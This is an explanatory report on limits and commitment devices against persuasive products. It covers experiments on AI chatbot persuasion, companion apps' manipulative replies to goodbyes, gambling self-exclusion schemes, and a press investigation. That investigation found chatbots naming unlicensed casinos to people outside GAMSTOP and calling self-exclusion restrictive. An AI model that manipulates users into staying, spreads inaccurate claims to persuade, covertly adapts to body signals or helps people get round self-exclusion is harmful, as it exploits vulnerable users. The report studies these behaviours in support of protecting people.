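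Lawsuits might change that calculation. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing addictive features from enjoyable ones by considering what people would choose in advance. People want to limit how much time they spend in future if a feature is addictive, but to allow themselves more if they simply enjoy it.

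### Limits people don't have to ask for

Default limits could reach people who would never set one themselves, because a naive person who sees no need for a limit has no reason to switch one off. In the simple version of Bao's model, someone who plans to watch for two minutes accepts a ten-minute limit because they don't expect to reach it, and when they do, it stops them. This works only if they have to decide about the limit before they start. If they can remove it with one tap in the tenth minute, they will be deciding while tempted, and most of the benefit disappears.

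According to the 2026 brief, most major platforms and devices already offer time limits, but few people use them, partly because the settings are buried in menus. Only 5% of the people who took the first survey in the 2020 experiment already used an app to limit their phone use, yet 89% set a limit when the researchers guided them through it. Allcott and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could require platforms and phone makers to prompt users regularly to consider a limit, or to give everyone a default limit that they can change or turn off. They favour tools that let people choose how much help they get, because some people have a much bigger problem than others. They expect voluntary limits to help teenagers less, because teenagers may not yet have settled views on how much social media is good for them.

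The experiment is better evidence for prompting people to set limits than for setting limits by default, since everyone in it chose their own. The prompt was a survey that asked people about their ideal use and then helped them set limits to match. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that merely offering the feature would probably have had less effect. Kovacs and colleagues found that frequency matters too, since occasional questions about difficulty helped keep people using HabitLab, while very frequent ones drove them away.

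Whoever sets a default limit also has to decide how long it should be. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2019 would have required companies to limit users to 30 minutes of social media a day by default. A limit that is too high may increase use. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, a newsletter article, describes a series of experiments in which people who set themselves a limit spent more time than people without one, unless the limit was very low. In the last experiment, participants who had to choose a limit between 10 and 40 seconds spent less time than those with no limit. Perhaps people treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up. But in at least one of the experiments the whole task lasted only five minutes, so the results may not apply to an evening at home.

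In 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could opt out of it. Bao cites a survey that put the average American user's time on TikTok at 58.4 minutes a day, so an average user would not reach the limit, although many teenagers may watch longer. Using the estimates from the short drama, Bao calculates that the best default for TikTok would be 12 minutes. Because this extrapolates from a single drama, the right number could easily be 20 or 30. A lower limit saves more time for each person who keeps it, but more people will switch it off. At 60 minutes, few people have a reason to switch it off, and the platform loses little viewing time.

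## Experiments on how persuasive AI systems are

Researchers have run several large experiments on how much a chatbot's arguments change what people think and do. Most are about politics, because opinions on policy are easy to measure before and after a conversation.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The average conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

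Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Giving models information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.4 points.

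The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with GPT-4o. A companion app could use the same method to choose the replies that keep people chatting longest, without a very large model or a detailed profile of each user. Personalization might still help such an app, because the 0.4 points it added here may understate what an app could do with months of private conversations.

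It is less clear which kind of training works best. Hackenburg and colleagues gained nothing by training models to imitate successful conversations. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in a study of 835 Americans who read short texts. Training a small model on persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive, but training it to prefer the better of two arguments added nothing.

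Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

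Newer models are more persuasive than campaign advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, talking to a model raised the share who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points on average, while a real campaign video raised it by 13.5. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had found no such advantage for older models.

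Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive on this issue, at 22 points, and xAI's Grok the least, at 19. Switching to a less persuasive assistant would therefore offer little protection. Every model in that experiment argued for the position it was given. Telling models to use facts made them more persuasive less reliably than in the British study, and it made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

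### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who had a talent for persuasion or long experience of it. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or an AI.

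| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their scores rose, but the increase could be due to chance. No one in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

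All the persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to convince, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI may not be more persuasive than someone the listener knows and trusts. A friend who says it's time for bed may therefore be more persuasive than a world champion was here. But users can't rely on noticing when a chatbot misleads them. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. This is a reason to check a chatbot's arguments with someone else before acting on them.

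The effects faded slowly. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After one month, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 British study, and after five weeks, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. Someone who must wait a week before raising a limit will therefore probably still believe most of what the chatbot persuaded them of. It is unknown whether repeated conversations, such as nightly ones with a companion app, make the effects last longer.

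### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, because someone can change their mind about a cause without acting on it. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

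The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised signing by 24 points.

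One of the more successful strategies, at 21 points, was helping people make a specific plan for carrying out the action. People also use this technique to keep their own resolutions. A chatbot could use it to help someone log off at a set time, or to get them to plan when they will come back.

Conversations had the largest effect on signing among people who already supported the cause. The user of a companion chatbot may be in a similar position when the hour runs out. They already enjoy the chats, so the chatbot only has to get them to act on their wish to keep chatting, not change their opinion.

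AI can also get people to give money. In the last of the experiments with experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by just under 7p, and the AI by 21p. But the canvassers had to type, and might have done better face to face. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

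Discussing a decision with a chatbot may persuade people much less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT and others with a person, and neither conversation changed what they gave. With only 572 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The results probably also differ because ChatGPT was giving advice, whereas the AI in the Save the Children experiment was instructed to raise money.

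In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a free e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 27% did. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61% did.

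A time limit would not have prevented this, and warnings barely helped. When the researchers told people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books, 56% still chose one, and the difference from people who weren't warned could be due to chance. Warnings may do more when the chatbot openly represents a campaign. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot intends to persuade reduces its effect on people's opinions about policy.

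Salvi and colleagues also let people exchange their book for $1, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and offered the exchange again. That share fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their mind. This resembles a cooling-off period in which the buyer learns how the seller influenced them, except that it lasted only minutes. People might reconsider more often if they had spent their own money.

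### Slower and shorter messages

One restriction did make AI less persuasive in the experiments with experts. Some of the models had to write at about the speed and length of a human debater. Their replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, while the unrestricted models sent 294 words per reply, almost instantly. The restricted models no longer had a lead over the coached debaters, and they changed opinions by 4.2 points less than the unrestricted models, a drop of about 30%.

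Both kinds of conversation lasted about six and a half turns, so participants received about 1,900 words in total from an unrestricted model and 350 from a restricted one. The number of factual claims fell from about 37 to 12. In the restricted conversations, participants spent about ten minutes waiting for replies. A cap on total minutes would have counted that waiting toward the limit, although the slower conversations were less persuasive.

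This suggests that limiting how fast and how much a chatbot writes may weaken persuasion more than limiting total time. That is only an inference, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a limit on total time. They also imposed the speed and length limits together, so either one might account for the whole effect. Even with both limits, the AI was as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

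The result may also not apply to actions. Slower, shorter replies contain fewer facts, but facts were the least effective way to get people to sign petitions, and a request to buy something or stay a little longer can fit in one sentence. The participants also didn't choose the restriction and couldn't remove it. A user who finds a 90-second wait irritating may soon switch it off, especially if the chatbot suggests it.

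A direct test would randomly vary the length of replies, whether they arrive at once or after a delay, and whether the conversation can last ten minutes or thirty. It would measure purchases and time spent as well as opinions, and let some participants remove the restriction. Much of the design work already exists. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists earlier designs, including a prompt after 20 minutes to decide whether to continue, and a 30-second delay before an AI's suggestion appears so that people can form their own view first.

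### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments on how companion apps respond when a user leaves. They began by collecting 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". No real user was leaving, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells".

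In five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative by the researchers' criteria, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, the wellness app, produced none, so the figure for all six is 31%. Each conversation was new and short, so these figures show that the apps use such replies even without a long relationship, but not what long-term users encounter. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), another study of AI companions, calls this type of design a "relationship-based deceptive pattern".

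A chatbot can reply to a goodbye only if the user says one, so someone can avoid that reply by simply closing the app. In records of real conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 12% of chats on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in more than half of the longest chats. Leaving without a goodbye takes no extra effort, though it may feel rude, and the app can still send a notification later.

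The researchers measured the effect of the replies in three experiments with 3,458 American adults in total. In the first, people talked for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot the researchers had built and then sent a prewritten goodbye. They could leave as soon as the chatbot replied or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, people read one of the replies, imagined it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

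| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
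| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages people sent after the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them. That reply kept people about 80 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. This is a small loss once, but an app can repeat the trick whenever the user tries to leave.

Curiosity explained why the promise of one more thing kept people in the conversation. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed, so in the earlier model's terms, the replies increased the pull of the extra hour without making it any better. With all the manipulative replies, anger led people to send more messages, often to protest or correct the chatbot, but not to stay longer. Guilt had no measurable effect, though it might in a relationship of several months. About three quarters of the people who wrote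 back to a manipulative reply said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening.

In the remaining experiment, the researchers varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye. The promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes as after 15, so cutting a session from 15 minutes to five would not have made it easier to leave. A limit on message length wouldn't have helped either, because the whole reply was two short sentences. A more promising device would close the chat when the user says goodbye, before the chatbot can answer.

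Companies might avoid these replies if they drove customers away, but the last column of the table suggests that this would not deter them from using the most effective one. People's intention to quit rose sharply when the AI refused to let the user go or claimed to exist only for the user. It did not rise at all when the AI promised one more thing, which was the most effective way to keep people in the chat. A company that tracked both measures would drop the replies that make people want to quit and keep the promise. However, these ratings came from people who read a single exchange and imagined using the app, and someone who hears the same promise every night may tire of it.

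### Signals from the body

A chatbot could also adapt to things the user doesn't tell it. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the model secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer how they felt and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about the data, they rated those conversations 1.4 points more persuasive than the others on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 53% of those with the data and 26% of those without.

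The study had only 24 participants, so the true effect could be much smaller than the measured one. When the researchers withheld the data, they also removed the instruction to infer feelings and adjust the tone, so that instruction may account for part of the difference. They told participants about the sensors halfway through every session, so they could not separate the effect of knowing about them from the effect of being in a later conversation.

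Still, the replies in this experiment were at most two sentences long, so a cap on length would not have prevented whatever effect there was. Refusing an app access to a watch or headset would have prevented it, and users can do that in advance, without having to notice the persuasion as it happens.

### Paid participants and real users

The participants in these experiments were paid, whereas real users can ignore a chatbot or close it, so the experiments may exaggerate how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) points out that nearly all research on persuasion by generative AI has used paid participants in laboratory settings, and argues for experiments with real users.

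Getting people to talk to a chatbot is a serious obstacle for political campaigns, however good the chatbot's arguments are. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues ran an ad on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot about immigration policy. The ad reached 8,253 people, but only 73 conversations included a second message from the user. A version without the payment produced 55 conversations of at least one message for about $200 in advertising.

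Once a conversation has started, people are less eager to leave than the objection implies. In the study of 19 models, participants could stop after two turns and receive the same fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. They had already set time aside for a survey, though, and may have felt they should finish it.

People open companion apps themselves, often every day, so the main concern is whether they can leave. The goodbye experiments could overestimate or underestimate how hard leaving is. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they might have left faster if they had wanted to sleep or had work in the morning. But they had talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes at most, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may find it much harder to leave.

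### A limit against an argument

No published experiment appears to have tested a commitment device while an AI system tried to talk the user out of it. Experiments on commitment, such as those with Phone Dashboard and *SwitchTube*, have tested limits on people's use of products that couldn't try to persuade them, and the participants in experiments on persuasion hadn't set any limits.

Researchers could study persuasion and commitment devices together by recruiting people who want to spend less time with a companion chatbot and asking them on a Sunday to choose a nightly time limit. Some could dismiss the limit with one tap, some would have to wait 20 minutes to lift it, and others couldn't lift it that night. Within each group, the chatbot would say a plain goodbye to half the users and try to keep the other half talking. The researchers would need to record time on every chatbot, not just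 this one, and ask people the following Sunday whether they still wanted the limit.

The experiment would measure how much more the persuasive chatbot weakens one kind of limit than another. Suppose that with a plain goodbye, users lift the one-tap limit on 30% of evenings and the limit with a wait on 20%. If persuasion raises these figures to 60% and 25%, the wait is worth its inconvenience. If both rise to 60%, a wait isn't enough, and people who want protection need a limit they can't lift that night. Researchers would be working against what participants had said they wanted, so the experiment would need careful consent and an easy way to withdraw. Companies that test different goodbyes on their own users may already have much of the data.

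## Gambling: limits in a business that profits when they fail

Gambling companies have long had customers who try to limit their own gambling. The companies earn more when customers break their limits, and they can change their games, their advertising and what their staff say. Some governments have still required them to offer limits or to turn away people who have asked to be barred. The results are the closest thing to a long record of how commitment devices work against a seller who adapts.

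Gambling is an imperfect comparison for chatbots. A poker machine can't argue with a player who stands up to leave, so any verbal persuasion has to come from staff, advertisements or phone calls. Gambling losses are in money, which is easier to count than the harm from staying up late with a chatbot. Someone who gives up gambling loses a pastime, whereas someone barred from every chatbot may lose a tool they need for work. Governments also license gambling companies and can make them check customers' identities. A national register of people barred from chatbots would require every provider to check identities too.

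### A limit available on every machine

The Australian state of Victoria put a voluntary limit system, YourPlay, on all its poker machines. Players could get a card at any venue, anonymously if they wished, and set a limit on the money or time they would spend. The machine then showed their spending and alerted them about the limit. This was a soft commitment because nobody had to use a card, and players who reached their limit could keep playing with the card still recording.

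Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues (2019) assessed the scheme for the state government in *Evaluation of YourPlay*. The technology was stable and delivered on time and within budget, and all 502 venues had installed it and trained their staff before the launch. But in 2017/18, players used the cards for only 0.01% of machine turnover in hotels and clubs. Other voluntary schemes had reached 0.8%, 1.2% and 13%, and the evaluators thought that between 1% and 5% should have been achievable. One venue reached 0.8%, and 170 had no card use.

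The evaluators also sent researchers to venues, posing as customers who wanted to join. They made 157 visits.

| What the researcher left with | Visits |
|---|---|
| A working card with the limit they had asked for | 24 |
| A working card, but not the limit they had asked for | 14 |
| A card that did not work | 31 |
| Only a loyalty card | 30 |
| No card | 58 |

Thirty people who had asked for help limiting their play left with loyalty cards, which give players points for gambling. The law required venues to offer YourPlay to anyone joining a loyalty scheme, but staff did so in only 31% of visits. Researchers heard at least one negative comment about YourPlay in 46 visits, and in 10 visits staff actively discouraged them from joining.

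Far more visits failed (119) than involved active discouragement. Staff often didn't know how to sign people up or what identification to ask for, and the equipment frequently broke down. Whetton and colleagues blame much of the low use on a lack of engagement by venues, "whether advertent or inadvertent". A hotel loses money while a poker machine is broken, but not while the device that issues limit cards is. Neglect can therefore do as much harm as deliberate obstruction, and it is much harder to punish.

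Failed sign-ups explain only part of the low use. By a rough calculation, use might have risen from 0.01% of turnover to 0.065% if every request had produced a working card with the right limit, instead of about one in six or seven. If staff had also offered YourPlay to every new loyalty member, use might have tripled to about 0.2%, still only a quarter of what the weakest of the other schemes achieved. Many players must have either never heard of the card or not wanted one. Some worried that the government would monitor them, and others may have expected to stop in time without help.

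Among people who used YourPlay, between 23% and 28% said they were more aware of their spending, and between 24% and 29% said it was easier to keep to their limits. About seven in ten users did not report each benefit, even though they had wanted a card and managed to get one. People who had used the card more often spent less per session, except those with a very large number of sessions. The evaluators suggest that users were learning to control their spending. Another possible explanation is that people who lost heavily stopped using the card.

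The scheme cost A$57.1 million over five years, and because so few people used it, the cost per person helped was high. Whetton and colleagues divided the total between the scheme's two aims and estimated a cost of about A$1,160 for each gambler who experienced less harm and A$3,940 for each who became better informed.

At the Melbourne casino, using the card could also work against its purpose by switching a machine to what the evaluators call "unrestricted mode", which relaxed the machine's own restrictions. Someone who picked up a card to gamble less might not have realized this, and the evaluators recommended making it clearer to players.

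The evaluators concluded that more publicity would not be enough unless the incentives changed. They suggested making venues pay if few of their customers used the cards, enforcing the existing penalties, or rewarding gamblers for using a card. They also asked the government to reconsider whether people who joined a loyalty scheme should get YourPlay unless they declined it. Making venues pay for low card use is the suggestion most relevant to AI companies. A provider can satisfy a rule that requires it to offer a limit by adding a setting that is hard to find, but if it has to pay when few people use the limit, it has a reason to make the setting work.

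### From optional to compulsory

Victoria has since moved towards compulsory limits. *Gambling Legislation Amendment (Pre-commitment and Carded Play) Bill 2024* (Tonkin, 2025), a briefing for the state parliament, describes how the Melbourne casino adopted compulsory cards and limits after a public inquiry in 2021. Katherine Copsey, a member of parliament, said in August 2025 that the limits had applied since late 2023 and that the regulator had just censured the casino's operator, Crown, for breaching them (Parliament of Victoria, *Poker machines*, 2025). Compulsory limits deal with low take-up, but they still rely on the seller to stop players who reach them.

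A bill to extend compulsory cards and limits to hotels and clubs passed in May 2025, the trade magazine Club Management reported. In July, the state government announced a trial of compulsory cards from September to November at all 43 venues with poker machines in three areas. *New Trial To Help Prevent Gambling Harm* (Premier of Victoria, 2025) states that players would need a card and "can set loss limits". Copsey objected that this made the limits optional. The gaming minister, Enver Erdogan, confirmed that players had to use a card but could decide whether to set a limit, and said the trial had always been about compulsory cards.

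Supporters of the reform criticised the trial. The Alliance for Gambling Reform's *Alliance pulls support for Vic pokies trial* (2025) called a trial without compulsory limits a waste of time because the casino had already been using the technology for over 18 months. Monash Council, one of the three councils in the trial areas, also refused to support it (*Media response Victorian Government pokies trial II*, 2025).

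In October, Copsey asked whether gambling interests had lobbied for the change. Erdogan replied that the department had consulted all 43 venues and their representative bodies about the settings, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Gambling harm* (2025). The businesses that would lose most from binding limits therefore had a say in how the government tested the limits, though this doesn't show that the venues asked for them to be optional.

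Erdogan said at a hearing in May 2026 that the trial had finished, according to the Public Accounts and Estimates Committee's *Inquiry into the 2026–27 Budget Estimates* (2026). No evaluation appears to have been published. An evaluation could show how many people set a limit once they have to hold a card, but not what happens when everyone must have a limit.

The Victorian government also has a conflict of interest, because it loses tax revenue if people keep to their limits. It collected A$1.4 billion in poker machine taxes in 2024, according to PubTIC, a trade publication for pubs. In its 2026 budget papers, quoted by The Straight, it forecast that machine revenue will decline as measures against gambling harm take effect in hotels and clubs. These measures include slower machines and a A$100 cap on the credit a player can load at once, so the forecast is weak evidence about the effect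 of loss limits in particular.

Experience in Sydney suggests that compulsory measures can reduce a casino's takings. PubTIC reports that average daily revenue at the Star casino was 17% lower than in the month before it had to introduce identity cards and restrict cash. The Star attributed the fall to these changes, but it was asking to postpone a tighter cash limit, which gave it a reason to emphasize the damage. Some of the money may have gone elsewhere. Australia's financial-crime agency claimed that illicit activity was moving from casinos to pubs and clubs, where the rules were looser. A pub operator in Victoria similarly argued that limits in pubs would push people to gamble online. The operator has an interest in saying so, but the evidence on self-exclusion shows that the risk is real.

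Other governments have also turned to compulsory limits. Under a bill that the Australian Capital Territory introduced in October 2026, people could play poker machines only if they had a verified account and had chosen a loss limit (Tupikova, 2026, *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*). Norway already requires limits on gambling sold by its state-owned company. That company has no private shareholders, but it still takes in more money when people lose more.

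### Barred from every licensed seller

Self-exclusion is a much stricter commitment than YourPlay. Sweden's register, Spelpaus, opened in January 2019. People can bar themselves for one, three, six or twelve months, and they cannot cancel early. Every licensed gambling site must check the register whenever someone logs in, and licensed companies may not send advertising directly to people on it. The Swedish Gambling Authority runs the register, so nobody has to visit a gambling site to sign up. *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* (Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 110,000 people were enrolled, roughly 1% of the population.

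Spelpaus therefore has no override, and the companies that would profit from one don't control the system. People can still work around it, however. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) and *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) each reported a survey that asked members of the same market-research panel whether they had gambled while excluded.

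| | May 2020 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 997 who had gambled online at least 10 times in the past year | 1,505 who had gambled at least once in the past year |
| Had ever used Spelpaus | 65 | 135 |
| Had gambled while excluded | 25 (38%) | 65 (49%) |
| Named online casinos | 13 | 40 |

Online casinos were the most common choice both times. The 2023 paper gives their share as 82% of those who gambled while excluded, which fits a base of 49 people rather than 65. Licensed casinos block people on the register, so most of this play was presumably on foreign sites without a Swedish licence.

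The rise from 38% to 49% is weak evidence that workarounds became more common. With groups this small, chance alone could produce it. The second survey also covered more than three years of possible exclusions, compared with less than a year and a half for the first, and it included people who gambled less often.

Both surveys may also exaggerate how often self-exclusion fails, because they included only people who had gambled in the past year. Suppose 100 people exclude themselves and 25 of them gamble anyway. Such a survey could include all 25, but of the 75 who stayed away, it could include only those who had gambled earlier in the year, before their exclusion began. If there were 25 of those, half of the self-excluders in the survey would have broken their exclusion, although the true share was a quarter.

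The surveys also counted forms of gambling that Spelpaus doesn't cover. In 2020, nine of the 25 had bought lottery tickets in shops or similar places, which is legal while excluded and much less dangerous for most people than an online casino. The share of self-excluders who had gambled at online casinos while excluded was 20% in 2020 and about 30% in 2022. In a separate survey by the Swedish Gambling Authority, cited by Tjernberg and colleagues, 25% had used unlicensed companies while excluded.

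But people may not admit to gambling while excluded, and those with the worst problems do it more. In 2022, 89% of those who had gambled while excluded were at moderate or high risk of a gambling problem, compared with 69% of those who had not. Most patients at a treatment clinic in southern Sweden in 2021 had excluded themselves, and most of these had continued to gamble. So the failure rate is probably closer to a quarter for everyone who signs up, and above half for people who later need treatment.

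These figures compare well with those for the commitment contracts for smoking and saving in the Philippines, which most signers failed to keep even though the contracts had no opponent. Spelpaus has to work while foreign casinos actively compete for Swedish gamblers. It may do better because it requires less of people. Savers had to make a deposit every week, but people on the register keep their commitment by doing nothing, and for some it lasted only a month.

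It is harder to show how much self-exclusion helps. Håkansson and Widinghoff describe a study by McCormick and collaborators in which people's scores on a test for gambling problems improved after a period of exclusion, though less among those who had gambled during it. People tend to exclude themselves at their worst moments, so some would have improved anyway, and those who stayed away may have had milder problems to begin with. Even so, the results don't suggest that an exclusion is worthless once someone has broken it.

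Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed 15 Spelpaus users, 11 of whom had used it more than once. The users described self-exclusion as a relief. One man valued the fact that "you can't just change your mind". For another participant, it protected the household from a relative with a severe problem who had wanted to gamble on the family's accounts. Six of the 15 had used foreign sites while excluded, and one woman said the register gave people who do so a false sense of security. Participants wanted these gaps closed, but they also wanted help getting into treatment and a more gradual return to gambling than the current system, which makes all the licensed sites available at once when the exclusion period ends.

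The participants had responded to social media advertisements for the research, so people who liked the register may have been more willing to talk. But their accounts explain why someone might sign up again after breaking an exclusion. If every licensed site is closed to them, someone with an impulse to gamble has to look for an unlicensed one, and some impulses will pass before they find one.

### Sellers who look for the excluded

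Britain's equivalent register is GAMSTOP, which all licensed online gambling companies must use. *Illegal online gambling*, a report by the British regulator, the Gambling Commission, describes a survey of 1,007 online gamblers in which 9% had signed up to GAMSTOP at some point. The share was 38% among those with the most serious gambling problems.

The Commission also held focus groups with people who had excluded themselves. Many had continued to gamble, usually on illegal sites they had found through a search engine. Some had not considered whether a site was legal, because they wanted to gamble immediately and could do so there.

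Participants said illegal companies also contacted them through emails, social media advertisements and phone calls. One man said the emails had "not on GAMSTOP" in the subject line. The phrase advertises the absence of a commitment device, which appeals almost only to people who have one. Sellers can therefore attract these people without seeing the register, which is confidential.

The Commission describes a 50-year-old woman it calls Harriet. After she had lost money gambling for years, her daughter helped her register with GAMSTOP, and her sister took over her bank accounts for a while. With two months of her self-exclusion left, Harriet wanted to play slot machines and found sites that would let her. Some threw her out in the middle of a game or miscalculated her winnings, and she had trouble withdrawing money. She came to distrust the sites, but by then they had her contact details.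 She changed her phone number and email address several times, but the calls and messages continued.

Harriet had a hard block and two relatives helping her, which is more protection than most chatbot users are likely to arrange. Her relatives could control her money and the law could control licensed companies, but neither could stop strangers from contacting her. We can't tell from a focus group how common this is, and the Commission chose participants who knew the problem firsthand. But her story fits Kőszegi's point about rivals undoing one seller's restraint. GAMSTOP binds every licensed company, so the remaining rivals are those that ignore the law.

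### Asking a chatbot for a way round

Until recently, a self-excluder who wanted another casino had to find one, compare unfamiliar sites and decide whether to trust them with money. A chatbot can now do much of that work. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026), an investigation for the journalists' group Investigate Europe, tested how readily chatbots would do it. It appeared in March 2026 with media partners including the Guardian.

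Over two weeks, reporters questioned seven chatbots in ten European countries, in the national languages. They asked for casinos with the biggest bonuses and for sites that would not require proof of age, among other things. In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites without a licence in Europe. When reporters asked for casinos outside GAMSTOP, all seven chatbots named sites that might let a self-excluded person play.

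The chatbots differed in how far they went:

| Chatbot | What the reporters found |
|---|---|
| Grok, Meta AI and Gemini | Recommended unlicensed sites in every country when asked for ones outside self-exclusion schemes or without identity checks |
| ChatGPT | Listed casinos outside GAMSTOP, with a warning that players must do their own safety checks; in Greece, recommended ten casinos that were all on the regulator's blacklist |
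| Copilot | In France, listed ten casinos without identity checks but said it did not encourage their use; in Austria, recommended unlicensed casinos |
| Le Chat | Routinely recommended illegal sites, including in France, where its maker is based |
| Claude | Was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed companies |

Besides listing names, some replies included arguments against self-exclusion, addressed to people who had probably signed up for it. Grok described the lighter regulation outside GAMSTOP as "more flexible and potentially more rewarding". Gemini told German users that casinos outside the national exclusion scheme "offer more freedom".

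Microsoft said Copilot draws on various websites, encourages users to review its sources and has several layers of protection against harmful recommendations. OpenAI said ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that in this case it had refused and given factual information and lawful alternatives. OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with the list of casinos the reporters describe. Meta, X, Mistral, Anthropic and Google did not respond to requests for comment.

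The reporters were not self-excluded gamblers, and they asked leading questions on purpose. They do not state how many replies they collected from each chatbot, so the table describes how the replies differed but does not measure rates. Companies have released new models since March, and these may answer differently.

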